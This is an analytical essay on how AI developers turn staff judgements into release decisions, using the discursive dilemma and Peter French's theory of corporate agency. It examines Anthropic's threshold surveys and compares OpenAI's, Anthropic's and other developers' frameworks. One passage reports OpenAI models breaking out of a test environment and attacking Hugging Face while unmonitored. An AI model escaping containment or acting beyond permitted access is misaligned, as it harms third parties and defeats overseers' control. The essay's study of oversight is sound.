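| Way out | What the panel gives up | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and derive the answer | Systematicity | Ship |
| Vote only on release | Completeness, since the panel has no view on the conditions | Do not ship |
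| Take the questions in a fixed order | Systematicity | Ship only if both conditions come before release |
| Require more than two-thirds for any judgement | Completeness | No view on any question |
| Let one person decide | Anonymity | Ship if A decides, otherwise do not ship |
| Discuss until views align | Universal domain | Depends on who changes their mind |

Voting on the conditions gives the company a decision with reasons, which it can publish and engineers can check. But the company then releases a model that two of the three reviewers think should not ship. The method also encourages tactical voting, because C, who wants to stop the release, can do so by falsely voting that the safeguards are too weak. The reviewers must also agree on which questions come first, and List and Pettit see no independent test for that. For example, someone who is more confident that a model is dangerous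 than that its tests were sound may reasonably infer that the tests missed something.

Voting only on release is the more cautious method when every condition has to hold. Anyone who favours release accepts all the conditions, so if most reviewers favour release, most also accept each condition. The panel therefore never releases a model that separate votes on the conditions would have blocked, though separate votes can approve a model that most reviewers would not release, as happens here. However, a panel that votes only on release cannot tell the engineers what to fix. If the engineers ask whether the safeguards are good enough, the panel has to stay silent or overrule the majority on one of the conditions.

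Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither method was always better and recommended a "metavote", in which judges discuss the methods and then vote on which to use. One consideration they listed was the seriousness of the consequences, which would favour a vote on release if shipping a dangerous model were much worse than delaying a safe one. But B and C know that voting on the conditions would ship this model, so if the metavote were held after they had made up their minds, they could choose the method that blocks it. A developer would do better to settle the method before it has the test results.

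When the order of questions is fixed, the panel votes on each one unless its earlier answers already settle it. If it takes release first and the tests second, it rejects release, accepts the tests and must conclude that the safeguards are too weak. If it takes the safeguards second instead, it must conclude that the tests were unsound. The order therefore affects both whether the model ships and which team the company blames for the delay.

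A supermajority rule guarantees consistency if its threshold is high enough. For *k* claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, each judgement needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. The panel has three claims, so each judgement needs more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then disagree with any one judgement, so at least one member agrees with all three. That member is consistent, so the judgements cannot conflict. A panel of nine would need seven votes for each judgement. A panel of three would need all three, and A, B and C are not unanimous on any claim. The panel would therefore reach no judgement, and whether the company ships the model or waits would depend on its default.

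Letting one person decide guarantees consistency only if that person's judgements are consistent, and List and Pettit assume that every member's are. This arrangement is close to common practice at developers, where an executive decides. List and Pettit observe that corporate directors implicitly have the authority to keep a company from "collective unreason", subject to appeal or a shareholder revolt. They also consider a weaker arrangement in which someone steps in only when the votes conflict.

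Discussion can remove the inconsistency without making everyone agree. Suppose an odd number of reviewers can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side and those who answer no are all on the other. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. A, B and C cannot form such a line, because each is outvoted on one question and so would have to stand at one of its two ends. If C came to think the safeguards too weak as well, the votes would be consistent and favour delaying the model. If C came to trust the tests, they would favour shipping it. List and Pettit leave open whether discussion reliably brings people's views closer together.

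### Groups as agents in their own right

The dilemma can also develop over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, each after a majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes this, the party must borrow, overrule that majority or withdraw an earlier promise. A developer is in the same position if it declares its tests sound in spring and its safeguards sufficient in summer, but its reviewers vote against release in autumn.

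The two philosophers later used this problem to argue that a group that keeps its views consistent over time, and acts on them, is an agent in its own right. An agent needs judgements that are stable and coherent enough to plan with. A group that adopts the majority's opinion on each new question may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes let its earlier commitments override what its members now think. Its view is then no longer a summary of theirs, and anyone predicting its behaviour has to look at its commitments. The employee-owned company is an extreme case, because voting on the conditions would commit it to a pay sacrifice that every owner opposes.

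One objection is that the members still determine the result through their votes on the conditions and a rule they adopted, without any additional mind. Defenders of group independence can accept this, because they claim only that the group's view on release may differ from the members' views on release. This means that "most reviewers oppose release" does not imply "the panel opposes release". But this independence is modest and hardly shows that a group has a mind.

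Consistency is not enough to make a group an agent, since even a spreadsheet can achieve it by counting the votes on each condition and calculating the conclusion from the results. An argument that the group is an agent must therefore also show that it acts on its views and revises them when the evidence changes. A panel that notices a conflict between its votes and re-examines the tests comes closer to meeting these requirements, though a critic can still reply that the reviewers, not the panel, noticed the conflict.

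A company's decisions may be consistent only because the same chief executive settles every release and remembers the earlier decisions. In that case, "the company's position" may just be that executive's opinion. The case for treating the company as a separate agent is stronger when a new chief executive upholds commitments that he or she would not have made. Even then, someone could agree with the whole argument about consistency and still think that groups only accept claims and never believe them. On that view, the company would be an agent that acts on a claim without believing it.

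### Why probabilities do not remove the problem

Asking the reviewers for probabilities instead of votes would show how confident they are, but a similar contradiction returns as soon as the company turns those probabilities into yes-or-no positions. List and Pettit treat combining probabilities as a separate task, because a judgement in their sense is either yes or no.

Suppose A gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two conditions, that the tests were sound and that the safeguards suffice. B gives 0.9 to the tests and 0.6 to the safeguards, and C gives 0.6 to the tests and 0.9 to the safeguards. The average is 0.8 for each condition. If the two conditions are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability that both hold is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A panel that accepts claims with a probability of at least 0.7 and rejects the rest will accept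 that the tests were sound and that the safeguards suffice, but reject the claim that both are true.

The same result can occur without disagreement. A single reviewer who gave each condition a probability of 0.8 would reach it with the same threshold, because each additional condition is another way to be wrong. For two independent, equally likely conditions to have a joint probability of 0.7, each needs a probability of about 0.84. With ten such conditions, each needs about 0.965.

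The figure of 0.64 assumes that the two conditions are independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, as tests and safeguards probably do, the chance that both hold is higher, up to 0.8. Because the reviewers disagree, the result also depends slightly on whether the panel averages or multiplies first. Multiplying each reviewer's own two probabilities gives 0.81 for A and 0.54 for B and C, which average to 0.63 instead of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.635, the panel would ship the model if it averaged first but not if it multiplied first.

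The company can avoid the contradiction by keeping the probabilities and applying a threshold only to the release decision. It would then have no yes-or-no position on whether its safeguards suffice. It would be accurate to report that the company is 80 percent confident they do, but saying only that the company thinks so would leave out the doubt that stopped the release.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

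Anthropic has published several attempts to turn its employees' judgements into a company determination. Until early 2026 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company's automated tests had become too easy to show whether a model had crossed the threshold, so it also asked its staff.

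For Claude Opus 4.5, whose system card appeared in November 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, and the company asked them whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic's rule was to treat this threshold as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold, though it would also consider written comments. None of the 18 thought the model crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a doubling of productivity. Under this rule, Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said yes.

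The February 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6 was less clear-cut. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff, this time including people who were not heavy users, whether better tooling was more than 50 percent likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic had set no threshold in advance, but it expected a model that had crossed AI R&D-4 to receive many affirmative answers across most or all of the company's research areas.

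Several of the five who answered yes had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this. For example, some thought the model unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either forecast an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then summarised the result as "0 of 16".

The inconsistency here was within individuals, whereas List and Pettit's theorem assumes that every member is consistent. A respondent who thinks the model can replace a researcher but cannot handle a week-long task can resolve the conflict by changing either answer. According to Anthropic, nobody still said after the follow-up that the model met the threshold. The company contacted only people who had answered yes, so the number of yes answers could fall but not rise. Someone who had answered "unlikely" after imagining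 too strict a threshold would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

The evaluation group METR criticised the survey on this and other grounds. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR disclosed that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

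METR also objected that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who chose it could all have thought the chance was 1 percent, or all have thought it was 49 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. This problem matters more than whether the right count was zero or one, because a company that wants to call a risk very low needs to know how far below 50 percent its staff would put the chance. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

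The original split would have given the same result under the rule for Opus 4.5, because five of 16 is less than half and the median productivity estimate was again 100 percent. The follow-up mainly affected how the company could describe its staff's views, since "0 of 16" suggests a consensus that the first answers did not show.

Anthropic based its determination primarily on the survey but did not treat the answers as votes. The evaluation team's report went to a separate internal team for criticism and then to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. This was like letting one person decide, except that two people did, and it allowed the company to take a position even if the 16 respondents disagreed. Anthropic also admitted that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and it prepared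 a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

In April 2026, the survey for Claude Mythos Preview had a smaller role. One of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but this time it held none. It called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Zvi objected that Anthropic should instead have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being one. The objection is fair, since the same results can be consistent with both possibilities. But most participants did not think the model was close to replacing a researcher, which is still some evidence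 that it was not.

The determination for Mythos Preview relied mainly on daily use of the model. Anthropic said the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones, and described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. By then the company had also changed the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey question about entry-level staff therefore no longer matched what the company had to decide.

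The new threshold could produce a discursive dilemma. Suppose one of three assessors thinks a model can replace the researchers, another thinks it is dramatically accelerating progress, and the third thinks neither. A majority would reject each claim, but two of the three would think the model had crossed the threshold, since either claim is enough. This cannot happen if a single consistent officer decides.

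Later system cards rely on other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic cited its staff's daily use, examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 uses, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again gives daily use as the most significant factor. It adds a test on real problems that the company's engineers had solved, on which Anthropic would expect a full replacement for its research staff to score at least 85 percent. Neither card's assessment of automated research includes a count of staff opinions. Readers in September could therefore attribute a determination to Anthropic but could not tell how many of its researchers agreed, whereas in February they could see that 11 people had first answered one way and five the other.

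## Who has the written authority to decide

Anthropic's written rules gave two officers the decision about Claude Opus 4.6, so it did not depend on a majority of the surveyed staff. The American philosopher Peter French based a theory of corporate action on rules of this kind in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979).

### How a vote becomes a company's act

French held that every corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organisation chart, which shows the posts in the company and who answers to whom, and recognition rules, which let people tell when a decision is the company's own. Some of these rules cover procedure, such as whose vote or signature a decision needs. Others cover policy, because French thought people act for a company's reasons only when what they do fits its established policies.

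In French's main example, three executives must decide whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. They have many papers from their subordinates, including factual reports, contingency plans and legal opinions. So many people have worked on these papers that the private motives of any one writer hardly matter. The executives settle the matter by a vote, as the company's rules authorise them to do. French concludes that one can truly describe their vote as Gulf Oil's decision.

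French's argument relies on Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have several true descriptions and a person may intend it under only some of them. Hamlet intends to kill the man behind the curtain but doesn't intend to kill Polonius, although they are the same man. Similarly, an executive may vote for Gulf Oil to join a cartel in order to please a superior. Under the company's rules, the same vote can also be described as Gulf Oil joining the cartel, and under that description the reasons are those in the company's policies and papers. French infers that the company has intentions of its own and is therefore an agent.

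A sceptic would say this only relabels what three executives did. They read the papers and voted, and nobody else formed an intention. A rule can also make almost any event count as an organisation's decision. If a club resolved that rain on 1 May would count as its decision to raise its fees, and it rained that day, the fees would go up, but nobody would think the club had formed an intention when it rained.

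French can reply that a decision structure, unlike rain, weighs reasons, because it gathers reports from many people and checks them against policy. He can add that the label is sometimes false. For example, if the same three executives agree over dinner to join the cartel, Gulf Oil has not yet decided to join.

That reply is good enough for decisions, because whether a developer has decided to release a model depends on who did what under which rule, not on its staff's private opinions. It is much weaker support for claims about what a company believes, because a rule can let an executive commit the company to a release without committing it to any view of the danger. The sceptic's objection is also stronger when fewer people take part. If one person can decide alone and can also rewrite the rules, "the company decided" adds little to "the chief executive decided". Outsiders can read the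 recognition rules in safety frameworks and check how close each developer comes to giving one person both powers.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated in April 2025) gives "all final decisions" to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the residual risk. Accepting a risk here means being willing to run it, not believing that the model is safe, so an executive could think a model somewhat dangerous and still accept the risk because the benefits seem larger.

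The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can approve or reject. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. If seven members split four to three and the chair sided with the three, the group's official recommendation could be the minority's. Readers cannot tell from a report that "the Safety Advisory Group recommended release" what most of its members thought.

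Leadership may also decide without the group. According to the appendix, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a release by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. For instance, an incremental update is covered if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly, and people can easily disagree about what counts as unexpected or significant. Deciding whether a model is covered can matter more than making a recommendation, because a model outside the framework needs neither a report nor advice.

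Under these rules, if the group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, a critic could fairly say that OpenAI had released the model against the advice of its own safety reviewers, but not that the chief executive had usurped the group's authority, because the group has no authority to decide on releases. On French's account, the release would be as much OpenAI's decision as one that every reviewer supported.

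The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't create another decision-maker, and refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment. In the framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers the risk acceptable.

OpenAI has different procedures for changing the two documents. Several officers, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, may propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. As with releases, the advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides. The person who decides on releases can therefore also change the rules for deciding, unless the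 board steps in. This is close to the situation where the sceptic's objection to French is strongest.

OpenAI can also change its organisation chart without changing Appendix B. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. As The Next Web pointed out, dividing the work puts risk analysts closer to the engineers but may leave no single team with an overall view of the risks. If so, the advisory group becomes more important, because the separate findings come together there before a decision.

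### Two officers at Anthropic

The procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Subject-matter experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

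The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting development or deployment plans. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

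The procedure is stricter when the case for going ahead rests on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. For example, if rivals' models created a 4 percent chance of catastrophe each year and Anthropic's next model would raise it to 4.1 percent, Anthropic could argue that its own contribution was small, even though the overall risk would be very high. If such an argument plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the decision.

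OpenAI's provision for responding to a rival's release also relies on marginal risk. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model lacks comparable ones and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions restrict what the company may do, but the chief executive or a designee still decides, as under the ordinary rule.

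| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Staff who test models and compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Subject-matter experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No designated body; colleagues and usually outsiders comment on the draft |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
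| Can reverse | The board | The policy names nobody |
| Must be told | The board's safety committee; staff may request a summary | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees; other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted report |
| Changes the rules | Leadership, after a recommendation from the advisory group | The board, consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the two officers |

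Anthropic's policy names nobody who can reverse its officers' decisions, but those decisions aren't necessarily final, because a board normally has general authority over a company's executives even if a safety policy doesn't mention it. OpenAI's board has a stated role in reviewing releases, while Anthropic's has one in approving certain Risk Reports and all changes to the policy.

The rule about employees also affects what outsiders can learn. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It then reduced the requirement to at least 200 people because some information was too sensitive to share more widely. An employee who says the company's reasoning is weak may therefore have read less of it than a colleague who defends it.

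### Other developers' rules

These documents change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a description of any framework needs a date. The 2025 frameworks of four other developers show how much the rules can vary.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) resembles OpenAI's arrangement. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment after receiving a recommendation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. A team, unlike a single executive, can face a discursive dilemma, so its decision may depend on whether members vote on each safeguard or only on the release.

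Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an appropriate corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. It gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Readers need to know which council reviewed the model to tell whose judgement counts, and this could also affect whether they should attribute the view to Google DeepMind or to its parent company.

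xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) relies on risk owners, who are responsible for particular risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Naming an owner makes it easier to hold someone accountable if the company neglects a risk. But responsibility for a risk is different from authority over a release, and someone can have the first without the second.

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered governance and how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. These totals don't reliably show how clearly a company states who decides, because it could state this clearly and still lose marks for setting no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

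### Where the rules run out

The most important gap in OpenAI's framework concerns its rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. OpenAI makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, but also lets leadership reject the group's recommendations. The gap would matter if the group found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive deployed the model anyway.

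A chief executive's decision to deploy against the group's advice could be read in two ways. On the first reading, the chief executive has replaced the group's judgement with his or her own, so OpenAI holds, through the person with final authority, that the safeguards are sufficient, and it has kept its rule. On the second, the group's finding stands and the chief executive has chosen to run the risk anyway, so OpenAI has broken its own requirement. The power to make "all final decisions" favours the first reading, but the text does not state that this power includes overruling the group on a question of fact. The chief executive could remove the doubt by stating in writing whether he or she thought the safeguards sufficient.

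Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between its two officers. The most natural reading is that both must agree, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. Either officer could then stop a release by withholding approval. This works for a release, because the company can wait, but not for a question of fact. If one officer thinks a model has crossed a threshold and the other disagrees, there is no default answer, and Anthropic would have no position on the threshold until one of them gave way or the board intervened.

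The chief executive might instead prevail as the more senior of the two, which would make the officer only an adviser. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who can appoint or remove them. If the chief executive can do both, the officer's veto may not last long. The policy requires the two to inform the board and the Trust after they approve a report, but not when they can't agree on one. The Trust might still hear of a deadlock in its regular briefings.

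It is also unclear who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision. The two officers review the Risk Report first, so they would probably judge whether their own decision needs further approval. They might consider a comparison with rivals only a supporting argument when a director would have considered it essential. The directors and trustees would see the report afterwards and could object, but by then the company might already have acted. Anthropic could close this gap by letting the board or the Trust make that judgement. It already has a similar arrangement for outside review, which the Trust can request even if the officers see no need.

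The policy also leaves a gap for releases between Risk Reports. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy's approval steps mention only Risk Reports. For these releases, the clearest written authority is the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions. This fits the April 2026 determination about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as that officer's judgement. However, it would be odd for a major release to need fewer named approvers than a periodic report.

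Even a clear rule is of limited use to outsiders if they cannot tell who applied it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that "we" had concluded the night before that Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. This was based on internal tests and expert assessments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews such results and can determine that a model has crossed a threshold, but the announcement did not mention the group. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, it again used "we", beginning with "we now believe".

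Readers can attribute both conclusions to OpenAI because the company published them in its own name. They cannot tell from these sentences whether the group reached the conclusions or an executive did, on the group's advice or without it. The framework also allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make final decisions and doesn't require the company to name that person. Adding one sentence to each announcement, stating which person or body made the determination, would solve the problem.

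### Standing policies and single releases

A safety framework is a standing policy that applies to many models, while a release decision applies to one model or a few. Reports often conflate the two, partly because the same executives announce both. Within two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic made one decision about its framework and one about a release.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) published its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. In making this determination, Anthropic applied the rules then in force to one model and did not change them.

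Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The commitment applied whatever other companies did.

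Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most advanced capabilities, the industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic stated that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, they would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

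The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But any developer can make it, citing the others as its reason for continuing. The new policy partly addresses this with commitments that depend on where competitors stand. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

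The rewrite changed what Anthropic had promised, but it did not release any model or change the finding about Opus 4.6. "Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause" is therefore a claim about its policy, and "Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold" is a claim about a determination. Someone could agree with one decision and disagree with the other. Under the current rules, the board must approve a change of policy, while the two officers can usually make a determination themselves.

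A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development or deployment even when none of its commitments calls for it. It did so on 30 November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

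The decision to pause covered several future models but did not change the written policy. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the latest. The company needs its board's approval to weaken the policy and must publish the new text with a record of the changes. The policy does not require these steps to end a voluntary pause.

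OpenAI's announcements in August 2026 combined decisions, a new standing rule and a plan to change its framework. The decisions concerned particular training runs. After its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The standing rule required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

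The monitoring requirement is a standing policy, even though OpenAI announced it in a blog post and not in a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. About the framework, the company said only that it would "evolve" the document. Someone who read only the framework would therefore miss a rule that the company was already applying. On French's account, established policy helps to determine which acts are the company's own, so it is risky to assume that a company's framework contains all its policies.

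### Official processes in Claude's constitution

Anthropic also refers to its decision-making processes in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 to describe the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. If Claude's principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Principals are the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as Anthropic itself and the businesses that use Claude.

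Anthropic argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and that a model that chose a different overseer for itself would be acting dangerously. It doesn't claim to be especially wise. Under the clause, Claude should not undermine Anthropic's decision, but the decision may be wrong, and Claude may disagree and say so.

Like French's recognition rules, the word "official" separates Anthropic from the people who work there. The constitution gives the example of someone at the company who tries to train Claude without authorisation. Even a senior employee's instructions wouldn't have the company's authority in that case. A model has to recognise someone as speaking for Anthropic or the company can't oversee it, but an insider could easily misuse a model that treated every employee as Anthropic.

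The clause is only as clear as the processes it relies on. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed about a threshold, Claude might have no official decision to respect. Claude also usually can't check whether a message that claims to come from Anthropic really does, and under the constitution it should be suspicious of such claims.

The same uncertainty could arise in a dispute about a release, like the one in a simulation where a fictional chief executive overrode contested test results. OpenAI's rules would make such an override the company's decision unless the board reversed it. Anthropic's rules, on the most natural reading, would require the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, without which the override would be only the chief executive's opinion.

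## When practice departs from the written rules

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive ordered a release without the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, and the engineers obeyed. Customers would be using the model, so Anthropic would have released it, even if the chief executive had no authority to act alone. To say what a developer has done, one has to know how its people behave as well as what its rules are.

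### Authority on paper and in practice

Formal authority is the right to decide that an organisation's written rules give to a person or body. Actual authority is the power to settle a question in practice, because other people will act on the answer. (Lawyers use "actual authority" differently, for the authority a company has really given to someone who acts for it.)

At a hypothetical developer, the written rules leave every release decision to the chief executive, but she lets the head of product approve minor updates. This is delegation, which means allowing another person to use part of one's formal authority. The head of product then starts approving major releases too, and the engineers carry them out, so he has actual but not formal authority over major releases. A week after one of these releases, the chief executive learns of it and approves it. This is ratification, the later approval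 of an unauthorised act by someone who could have authorised it beforehand. Ratification requires knowledge of the facts, so she would not have ratified the release if she had thought it was a minor update.

Two years later, everyone takes major releases to the head of product, and a manager who goes to the chief executive instead gets a reprimand. The arrangement is now a custom, an unwritten practice that members treat as the proper way to do things. The reprimand distinguishes it from a habit. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that where people have a rule, and not just a habit, they criticise anyone who departs from it and think the criticism justified.

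### The Bing test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a review process for powerful models under a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

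In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

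Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. When the article came out, he reversed his account and said that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but that the tests had received approval later.

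Microsoft's denial misled people before the company corrected it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. The NZ Herald's copy of the article has only the denial. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious. Shaw introduced his correction with "After more research", which suggests that he had not known the facts when he first spoke for the company.

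The test was Microsoft's act, because its employees ran it on its search engine as part of their jobs. Saying that the Bing team ran it would be more precise, since others at the company may not have known about it. The test was not OpenAI's act, although OpenAI had built the model.

The later approval might have been a ratification if the people who gave it knew what had happened in India and were free to refuse. Shaw did not explain who they were or exactly what they approved. Approval of the finished product in early 2023 would not cover an earlier test of a different version. Even a proper ratification could not replace a prior review, because by then the users in India had already seen the model's replies.

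The test came up again in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of illegally abandoning its non-profit origins. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a witness named Campbell thought the test carried little risk but the precedent mattered. The same article lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Altman had not run Microsoft's test, but the directors could fairly ask what he knew about it and whether he had told them.

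### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI had its own dispute about the joint board in 2023, over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, needed a review. The main evidence is a video deposition by Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, which Harrison Dupré (2026) described in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board, and she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth.

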